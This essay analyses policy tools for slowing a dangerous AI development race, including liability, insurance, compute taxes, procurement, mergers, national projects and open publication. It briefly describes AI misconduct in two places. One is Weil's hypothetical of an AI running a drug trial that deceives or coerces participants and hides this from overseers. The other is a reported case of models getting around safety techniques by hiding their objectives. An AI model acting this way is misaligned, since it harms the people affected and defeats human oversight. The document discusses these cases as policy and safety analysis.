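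Proving negligence against an AI company can be very hard. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI's complexity can obscure what went wrong, so a victim may lose even when someone probably made a mistake. American product liability is supposed to be strict, but for faulty designs and missing warnings it has moved back towards a negligence standard, so victims usually have to show that the maker could reasonably have designed the product differently or given a better warning.

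Negligence also gives companies less reason to look for new precautions than strict liability does. Under negligence, a company that follows standard practice pays nothing, even if its models are still dangerous. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that this is a poor incentive in a field where nobody yet knows how to make very capable models safe. Under strict liability, a company saves money by discovering any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

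Strict liability should also affect the pace of development more than negligence liability does. A court deciding a negligence case asks how carefully a company built its model, but rarely whether it should have waited six months to build it. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes must consider both how carefully to build a model and when to build it.

Critics worry that strict liability would discourage useful work, since AI companies would pay for the harm their products cause without capturing all the benefits. Weil replies that governments can subsidise those benefits without excusing companies from paying for harm. Amodei takes a middle position. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he opposes any weakening of existing liability, but wants companies to pay when they "fail to exercise reasonable care", which is the negligence standard.

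### When the harm is bigger than the company

Neither rule works well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it has. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of this "judgment-proof problem", in which companies disregard any liability beyond their assets.

Suppose a company has $500 billion that a court could seize, and releasing its new model carries a 0.2% chance of a disaster. Even under perfect strict liability, its expected payment stops growing once the harm passes $500 billion:

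| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm to others | Company's expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $200 million | $200 million |
| $1 trillion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $20 billion | $1 billion |

If a $1.5 billion precaution would remove the danger, it would be worth buying for society in the last two cases, but the company would lose money by buying it. The $500 billion figure is also high, because a company's shares would collapse after a disaster and victims could claim only its cash, chips and other property.

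The problem is worse in Gan's race model, where a catastrophe leaves the companies with nothing for a court to take. Making them bear the full hazard of their own research would therefore mean charging them before any catastrophe.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes collecting the money after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

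However, an award of $2 billion matches the risk only if every such deployment leads to a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, the company expects to pay $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to match the risk. If one in a thousand does, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which brings back the original problem. For a company with $500 billion, the scheme can work fully only if at least one in 250 of these deployments leads to a successful lawsuit. Weil accepts that the approach fails if such warning shots are unlikely.

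American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times that loss would be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times the loss. But in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice, but a statute couldn't remove the constitutional limit.

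Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. If one side's experts put it at 0.02% and the other side's at 2%, the award could be anywhere from $200 million to $20 billion. Weil answers that regulators need the same estimate, and have to make it before anyone has seen the system fail. That seems right, though a regulator who gets the number wrong can correct it more easily than a court can.

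A company might also prevent embarrassing small accidents without reducing the larger risk. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and proposes basing damages on how strongly the small harm is correlated with the larger risk.

The biggest gap in liability, for someone trying to change the race, is that it can't cover the harm a company does by hurrying its rivals. In Weil's example, Meta releases a model for anyone to use, and it helps Chinese companies approach the frontier. OpenAI then feels more pressure, takes less care, and releases something harmful. No court would make Meta pay for that harm. Liability can therefore make companies bear more of the hazard externality, but it doesn't change the prize for winning.

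### What insurers can price

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could deploy a model only if it found an insurer or persuaded investors to put up enough capital to do without one. The company would start paying for the risk on the day of release, and a cautious outsider would have to approve first. Like other rules that apply only at release, though, this one could leave internal research unaffected.

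Insurers can price harms that happen often, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files or leaking private data. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but that expectation doesn't extend to catastrophic risks.

Insurers have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk. Suppose companies had released 100 frontier models without a disaster. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record would still be consistent with a risk of up to 3% per release. For a harm of $1 trillion, a fair premium per release could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to $30 billion. This range assumes that the next model is as dangerous as the previous 100, although it would probably be more capable than any of them.

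Insurers could use expert opinion instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. Spread evenly, that is about 4.7% a year, so $100 billion of cover would cost the industry at least $4.7 billion a year. Three leading companies could afford to split that equally, since each share would be about 2% of Anthropic's current revenue.

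Finding an insurer that could pay out $100 billion in the first year is harder. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe may cost more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The survey figure is also a poor basis for a premium, because it includes disasters for which no insured company would be liable.

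Developers could insure each other through a mutual insurer, a company owned by its policyholders. American nuclear plants do something similar under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance, and all of them share the cost of any claims above that, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Each operator therefore has good reason to worry about safety at other plants.

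That would be useful in the AI race, but power plants compete much less than AI companies, so they can inspect each other without giving away many secrets. A mutual with three members would also spread risk poorly. If the members split every claim equally, a careless company would pay only a third of the cost of its own accident. The mutual would need independent inspectors who could raise one member's premium without showing its research to the others.

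Weil opposes the Price-Anderson approach because it caps companies' liability and leaves the public to bear the largest losses. He thinks a cap is more acceptable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a plant safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is by a scholar who favours strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophes. A cap makes insurance easier to buy and victims more likely to receive something, but it does little to deter companies from risking losses above the limit. The case for a cap is therefore stronger if the aim is compensation.

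### Trading legal protection for certification

Some proposals would offer companies protection from lawsuits if they meet a safety standard. Early versions of California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models. The developer of a certified model would have had a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage.

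Supporters argue that companies would get clear standards in advance instead of finding out years later what a jury considers reasonable. The offer would also attract companies that might resist a mandatory rule.

The main objection is that a protected company has much less reason to do more than the certificate requires. In the earlier example, the company expected to pay $1 billion for a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If certification required precautions that cut the chance to 0.1%, a company without legal protection would still expect to pay $500 million, so it would buy any further precaution that saved more than it cost. Complete protection would remove that incentive. The trade improves safety only if the certificate requires more than companies would have done for fear of lawsuits. Like private regulators, certifiers that compete for developers' business may be lenient.

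Amodei says complying with AI law should not shield a company from liability, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees, though neither thinks liability alone is enough. A milder version of SB 813 could let a company show its certificate to the jury as evidence of care. The company would then have a reason to get certified, but would still need to take other precautions because the certificate would not shield it from liability.

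### Taxing or subsidising computing power

Governments usually tax harms they can measure, such as carbon emissions. Weil thinks a tax on AI risk would be difficult because nobody can say how much danger a particular decision adds. Taxing the winner's profits would reduce the prize for winning the race, as profit caps do. A tax on computing power would be easier to collect, though, because the government could simply count chips.

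Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model how companies would respond. Each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, with these results:

*p* = *B*·*X*ₚ^β and *s* = *A*·*X*ₛ^α / *p*^θ

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts spent on performance and safety, and *A* and *B* are constants. A company's chance of winning is its performance, *p*, as a share of all companies' total performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are *s*, so an *s* of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β determine how fast safety and performance grow with computing power, and θ determines how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

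If computing power gets cheaper and a company doubles both amounts, its odds of safety are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). The company therefore becomes less safe if θ is greater than α/β, and safer if θ is smaller. For example, if α and β are both 0.5, a 90% chance of avoiding disaster falls to about 86% when θ is 2 and rises to about 91% when θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues find that the same cutoff determines whether cheaper computing power makes the race more or less safe when identical companies respond to each other.

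So a tax on computing power should slow development either way, but it improves safety only if safety gets harder quickly enough as models improve. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. This suggests that θ is positive, but nobody has measured whether it is above the cutoff. If it isn't, the tax would make the race slower but more dangerous, because companies would cut back on safety research too.

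Helping just one company is even less predictable. If the subsidy is very large, rivals can barely compete, so the favoured company can concentrate on safety, and the chance of disaster in the model approaches zero. This result assumes that the company cares only about winning. A company that also values better models for their own sake would put some of the cheap computing power into performance.

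A modest subsidy often does harm, even if it goes to the more careful company, because the recipient's rivals cut corners to keep up. When companies differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one. That company can then relax a little, and its more careful rival won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up. Few legislators would vote for this. The result also calls for caution because Jensen and colleagues tested their claims numerically at selected values instead of proving them, and companies in the model can't enter or leave the race.

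Restricting the subsidy to safety research doesn't fully solve the problem. If a company already spends $5 billion on computing for safety research and the government gives it another $5 billion, it can move its own money to improving performance and do no more safety work than before. To prevent this, the subsidy would have to match only safety spending above the company's existing level, and auditors would have to verify the increase.

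### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Governments also affect the race as customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

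In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

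In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, ruling that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Together, the rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own systems but not cut Anthropic off from everyone who works for the military.

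On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it.

The dispute has made such limits more expensive to keep. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The contract itself mattered much less, since OpenAI's was worth up to $200 million over two years and Anthropic now earns that much in about a day. Rivals also gained from Anthropic's refusal. By September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, including OpenAI's and xAI's, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).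 In terms of Askell and colleagues' inequality, the government lowered the payoff for a company that is careful alone and raised the reward for its less careful rivals.

That doesn't prove the limits were a bad commercial decision. Anthropic still held the largest public offering on record that November. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting it, so the refusal may have helped it recruit. But a smaller company that depended on government work might not have survived the same treatment, and its founders would probably have accepted the department's terms.

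The pressure may also affect how companies train their models. Biddle (2026) obtained a contract document, described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, in which the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the document was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon removed it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. If OpenAI's account is right, a company could still turn down such a demand without being blacklisted.

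The department has a reasonable argument that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful missions the military can carry out. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in their other work. That wider punishment would do the most to discourage other companies from setting limits.

These were limits on use, so dropping them would not have made Anthropic develop models any faster. But companies may expect similar treatment if they delay a model that an official wants, which could discourage other safety measures.

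### Does public money reward speed or care?

The department's explanation suggests that it mostly rewards companies for staying near the frontier. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told reporters that relying on one company had been a mistake because that company might not have "kept up with the frontier". He wants several suppliers because the leader keeps changing.

Buying from several companies could nevertheless weaken the race, depending on how the government divides the money. Suppose it spends $3 billion a year on frontier models. If all of it goes to the company with the best model, being first is worth $3 billion a year. If the government instead splits it equally among three companies that pass a safety test, being first earns nothing extra, while failing the test costs a company $1 billion a year. The companies' models would still have to be capable enough to qualify, so the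 government should base that requirement on what the job needs, not on what the best model can do.

Governments have used their purchasing to promote safety before. In the mid-1980s the US government ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags, when very few American cars had them. The order gave Ford a reason to start making cars with airbags. Governments could similarly pay extra for AI models that pass independent tests for deception, or require suppliers to admit outside evaluators. They could also guarantee that a company won't lose its contract if it delays an upgrade while it fixes a safety problem.

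Even $3 billion is small compared with the companies' private sales, so these terms would have more effect if the government also required them of its contractors. Hospitals, banks and state governments could copy them too.

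## Merging, splitting or pooling developers

A government that spreads its contracts across several companies helps keep them all in the race. It can also change the number of competitors more directly, by allowing or blocking mergers, breaking companies up, or moving frontier development into a single project. Competition authorities usually assume that more rivals are better because customers get lower prices and better products, but in race models more rivals usually make development faster and more dangerous. A regulator may therefore have to choose between benefits to customers and safety.

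### What the number of companies changes

In Gan's model, the racing hurdle is the cut in hazard that a company demands before it accepts a month of delay. The hurdle is 5.0% with two companies, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. It rises partly because each company carries a smaller part of the industry's hazard, so it ignores more of the danger, and partly because each has one more rival to take the prize from by arriving early. The contest for the prize accounts for 4.5 of the 5.0 percentage points with two companies, 7.5 of the 8.3 with three and 9.6 of the 10.6 with four.

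These figures assume that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many companies there are, and that the companies share it equally. This isolates the effect on incentives, but it also means that a company leaving the race doesn't reduce the total hazard at that speed. Gan therefore considers a second version, in which each company carries a fixed hazard of its own, equal to a third of the original total. The last three columns below show approximate solutions for that version.

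| Companies | Hurdle, total hazard fixed | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe | Hurdle, hazard fixed per company | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% | 0.75% | 55 months | 4% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 28 months | 53% | 7.5% | 20 months | 55% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 15 months | 81% | 8.0% | 19 months | 83% |
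| 5 | 12.5% | 15 months | 81% | 7.5% | 20 months | 87% |

Going from three companies to two adds almost ten months to the takeoff period in the first version, but only about two in the second. The chance of catastrophe still falls by about 20 percentage points, mostly because there is one fewer project that could go wrong. If one company closed and the other two kept their old speed, the chance would fall to 60%.

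Adding a fourth company has the opposite effect in the second version. The companies slow down slightly because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize, but the danger rises to 83%. A regulator who measured only pace would wrongly conclude that the new company had made the race safer.

The second version seems more realistic for accidents inside companies, since every company that trains a dangerous model can lose control of it. A merger would then reduce the danger only if the merged company closed one of its two development programmes. A merger may also do little to slow a crowded industry. In the table's first version, companies put as much computing power as they can into research whether there are four or five of them, so a merger that reduces five to four changes neither the pace nor the risk.

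In Gan's model, each company has its own computing power, so removing a company also removes its chips. In a real merger, the new owner would keep them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model this more closely by dividing a fixed pool of resources among more or fewer companies. Each company splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the risk but slows the company down. The more companies there are, the more of the pool goes to speed. Merging companies therefore makes the race slower and safer in their model, even though the pool stays the same size.

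They also find that a company can expect to gain from reaching AGI as long as the number of companies stays below a critical level. Above that level, each company expects AGI to do it more harm than good but races anyway. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

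The critical number of companies affects whether restricting computing power makes AGI safer. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer companies than the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety. With more companies than that, it makes AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That advice is hard to apply because the critical number depends on how valuable AGI would be and how bad a catastrophe would be, and nobody can measure either well.

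Having fewer companies would also have drawbacks. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power." They have an interest in saying so, but they are probably right on all three points. A merger would leave fewer independent teams to test each other's models. Much also depends on which company's practices survive, since a careless company could buy a careful one.

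### OpenAI's promise to step aside

A company can also leave the race. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

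This trigger seems unlikely to work in a close race. Suppose OpenAI and two evenly matched rivals each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Read literally, the trigger would apply to both rivals, and if they had made the same promise, each company would have to assist the other two. If "success" means building AGI first, none of them qualifies, because each has at most a one-in-three chance.

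On that second reading, a rival would need a large lead. In Gan's model, a company needs to be about nine months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other to have an even chance of winning the prize. Winning the prize isn't quite the same as arriving first, so this is only a rough estimate of the lead needed. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

OpenAI also wrote in its charter that it must stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective. The better it succeeds, the less likely a rival is to get far enough ahead for OpenAI to help it. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the rival was careful enough to deserve help, and like most frontier companies, it seems to believe that it is more careful than the others.

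In April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of principles without this promise (Euronews, 2026). In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is vaguer than the promise, but it may suit a close race better because it doesn't require anyone to be clearly ahead. The new principles don't mention the charter, so it is unclear whether the old promise still stands.

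Even if OpenAI kept the promise, the race might not slow down. There would be two leading American companies instead of three, but OpenAI's chips and researchers could help one of them go faster. A founder writing a similar promise today should limit the assistance to safety work and let an outside evaluator decide when a rival's lead is large enough.

### Mergers, partnerships and break-ups

Two leading developers would find it very difficult to merge under American law. The Clayton Act prohibits mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and the purpose of this merger would be to lessen it. To measure concentration, regulators square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. A market split equally among three companies scores about 3,330. If two of them merged, the score would rise by about 2,220, to about 5,560. Under their 2023 guidelines, American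 regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the score by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800.

Companies have mostly formed partnerships instead. In January 2025 the FTC (2025) published a staff report on the partnerships between the largest cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft) and two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares of the developers' revenue or equity and, in some cases, rights to be consulted on decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give the investors sensitive technical information. The report didn't block or undo any partnership.

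The UK's Competition and Markets Authority didn't stop these partnerships either. It decided in 2024 that Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, and reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in March 2025.

American attempts to break up technology companies have also had little success. In November 2024, in its case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including a stake in Anthropic, but dropped the request four months later. In September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Two months later, another judge rejected the FTC's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. According to Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, the FTC is now investigating companies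 including OpenAI and Anthropic over their treatment of customers, which is a separate matter from whether they may merge.

Blocking the partnerships might not have increased competition. OpenAI could hardly have trained its largest models without Microsoft's money, and Anthropic relied heavily on Amazon and Google. If regulators had stopped these investments, Google might have had fewer rivals at the frontier and less reason to hurry.

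Breaking up a technology giant could also either speed up or slow down the race. If a court separated Google DeepMind from Google, the number of frontier developers would stay the same, but the new company would lose funding from Google's advertising profits. It might be unable to afford the largest training runs, or it might hurry to impress investors. A legislator who wanted to slow the race would have to know which effect was larger, but existing race models don't include a company's need to raise money.

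In February 2026 Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in a deal that valued the two together at about $1.25 trillion. The merger didn't change the number of frontier developers, because SpaceX had not been building frontier models. Control didn't change much either, since Musk already ran both companies. But xAI gained a parent with revenue from rockets and satellite internet, which could help it buy more computing power. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources for companies bring AGI sooner, and the effect on safety depends on how crowded the race is.

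A deal between Microsoft and Inflection, a chatbot company, came closer to removing a competitor. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and agreed to pay about $650 million, mostly to license its models. The British authority treated the hiring as a merger, but cleared it. Inflection stopped competing at the frontier, but Microsoft put its new employees to work on its own models.

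### One project instead of several

Some people want to replace competing companies with a single project, which would go well beyond an agreement between independent companies. It could be a national project with one government in charge, or a joint laboratory or consortium with control divided among several countries.

| Model | Who would control it | What it could do for the race | Main weakness |
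|---|---|---|---|
| National project | One government | End the contest between domestic companies | Other governments may start their own |
| Joint laboratory, like CERN | Member states together | Remove the contest among members | Slow to set up, and companies would have to give up their lead |
| Consortium, like Intelsat | Members, with votes weighted by their stakes | Let a few countries start and others join later | The largest member may dominate |

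In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains that the president might be able to use the Defense Production Act to direct scarce computing power to such a project. This could effectively ban frontier training elsewhere without the government taking over any company, though experts dispute whether the law allows it. One argument for a national project is that private companies may be unable to protect their model weights from foreign governments without state help. The commission was not trying to slow development, however, as it wanted a project "dedicated to racing".

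The best-known model for a joint project is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which 12 countries founded in 1954. In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed. One is a "CERN for AI", which he calls the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) describes a plan in which the main companies would merge, or do their research through one international consortium, which would supply models to the participating countries.

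Altman reportedly prefers international oversight, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would leave the companies separate. He said the remaining possibility, that one company pulls so far ahead that it can "melt everyone else's GPUs", would be terrible. But he also reportedly told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors. Competition is the main difficulty with a joint laboratory. CERN's founders needed a machine that none of them could easily afford alone, and CERN's discoveries had little immediate commercial value. Frontier AI companies can already raise enormous sums, and would have to give up a prize that each thinks it might win.

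Intelsat, an international consortium set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, involved commercial interests from the start. Members had votes in proportion to their stakes, and the American member, Comsat, began with about 61%. Members later agreed to consult Intelsat before setting up competing international systems. Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit, have suggested Intelsat as a model for AGI because a leading country can start quickly and still offer others a share. But the Soviet Union stayed out and founded its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. China might respond similarly to an American-led AI consortium.

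A second project would undo much of the benefit. A single project with no rivals would have a hurdle of 0.25% in Gan's model, the same as under a common rule. Two national projects would have a hurdle of 5.0% if the prize stayed the same relative to what the loser keeps. But if both governments believed the loser would end up with nothing, the hurdle would be 2 × 0.25% + 7.5%, or 8.0%, and the race would be almost as intense as the one among three companies.

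Governments might also accept greater risks than companies would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race between states would leave less time to make AI safe and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. Officials who thought falling behind was unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. A report from RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that incentives will keep favouring speed until countries design ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the dangers. Fudenberg and Koh think their model of two companies might also apply to the United States and China, so two national projects could perhaps slow down together. But they would find it harder to check on each other, because governments can keep their projects secret.

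The other main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. If it produced AI far more capable than anyone else's, the people controlling it would gain an advantage over their own courts, legislature and voters as well as over foreign rivals. Secrecy would make this harder for the public to notice. In 2026 Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department's terms, and the department could buy from another company, but a single national project would leave no independent company able to refuse.

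### Safety features for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a national project is a good idea, but proposes seven features to make one safer:

- Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They also report whenever effective computing power grows by a set multiple, or a model shows a dangerous capability on an agreed list.
- Both technical staff and leaders can start an emergency pause, and the project has to show that the next stage is safe before beginning it.
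- A board of technical experts can approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems. Congress gives it this authority in law.
- Internal auditors check how the project manages risks, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- A geopolitics division follows other countries' progress and plans for crises, including stolen model weights and attempts by insiders to seize power.
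- Another team develops ways to verify future international limits on AI.
- The board sets limits on automated research, with stricter oversight as the research speeds up.

For urgent dangers, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that carries urgent intelligence to the president and other top American officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could also challenge a decision anonymously through a representative, and someone would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it.

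The board's legal authority is probably the most important of these features, because the government would be both the developer and the regulator. The United States tried that arrangement with nuclear power, when the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety until Congress split the two roles in 1974. A board would face the same conflict if the president could dismiss its members for ordering a pause, so Congress would have to protect their jobs as well as define their powers.

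A government could also start a cautious public project and leave the private companies alone. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this can make the race safer in some circumstances by leading private companies to take more care. This is consistent with Gan's result that an extra competitor makes the race worse, because Gan's extra company wants the prize as much as the others do, while the public project would put safety ahead of speed. A legislator who funded such a project would have to keep it cautious, even if ministers later complained that it was losing.

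### Publishing every discovery at once

Companies could stay separate and still lose most of their reason to race if none could get ahead. Gan considers an ideal form of open source, in which every company immediately publishes whatever it learns about making AI more capable, so they all work from the same frontier.

Suppose one of three companies does enough extra research to bring its next model forward by a week. If it keeps its methods secret, it gains a week on its rivals and adds only its own share of the industry's hazard. If it publishes them, all three companies arrive a week sooner, so its chance of the prize stays at one in three and it faces the added hazard from all three. A company that publishes therefore weighs all the added hazard against the small benefit of arriving sooner, as an industry under a common rule would.

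Publication therefore lowers the racing hurdle from 8.3% to 0.25% and nearly stops capability research, as a common rule with no limit on delay would. Publication works better than removing only the contest, because each company also considers the danger it creates for the others.

Some historical evidence supports the idea that sharing discoveries weakens the incentive to make them. In 1917 the US government pressed American aircraft makers to put their patents into a common pool. The Justice Department sued the pool's managers in 1972, arguing that the pool had reduced competition in research, and it ended in 1975. But aircraft improved enormously over those decades, partly because of military spending, so the pool almost certainly did not bring research close to a halt.

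The result for AI is also fragile. A company that publishes a month late keeps a month's head start, which in Gan's model raises its chance of winning the prize from 33% to 35%. It has a similar reason to keep its best discoveries secret entirely. A law would therefore have to require publication, and inspectors would have to find unreported discoveries. Finding them is much harder than counting chips, because a valuable training method might fit on a page.

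Publication also helps people outside the group. Foreign companies could use the findings immediately, so a country that required publication would give up much of its lead. Gan's model leaves out this effect. Criminals could use published methods or models to build systems without safeguards, and nobody could recall the information afterwards. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

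Sharing only among approved domestic companies would reduce these problems, but it would require tight security at each one. Thousands of employees might have access to each discovery, and a spy would need to get into only one company to learn what all of them knew.

Companies can share safety findings with much less danger, though this doesn't remove anyone's lead. In Gan's model, racing companies would respond by speeding up, which would cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the safety gain, but the rest would remain, and rivals could start sharing without first agreeing to slow down.
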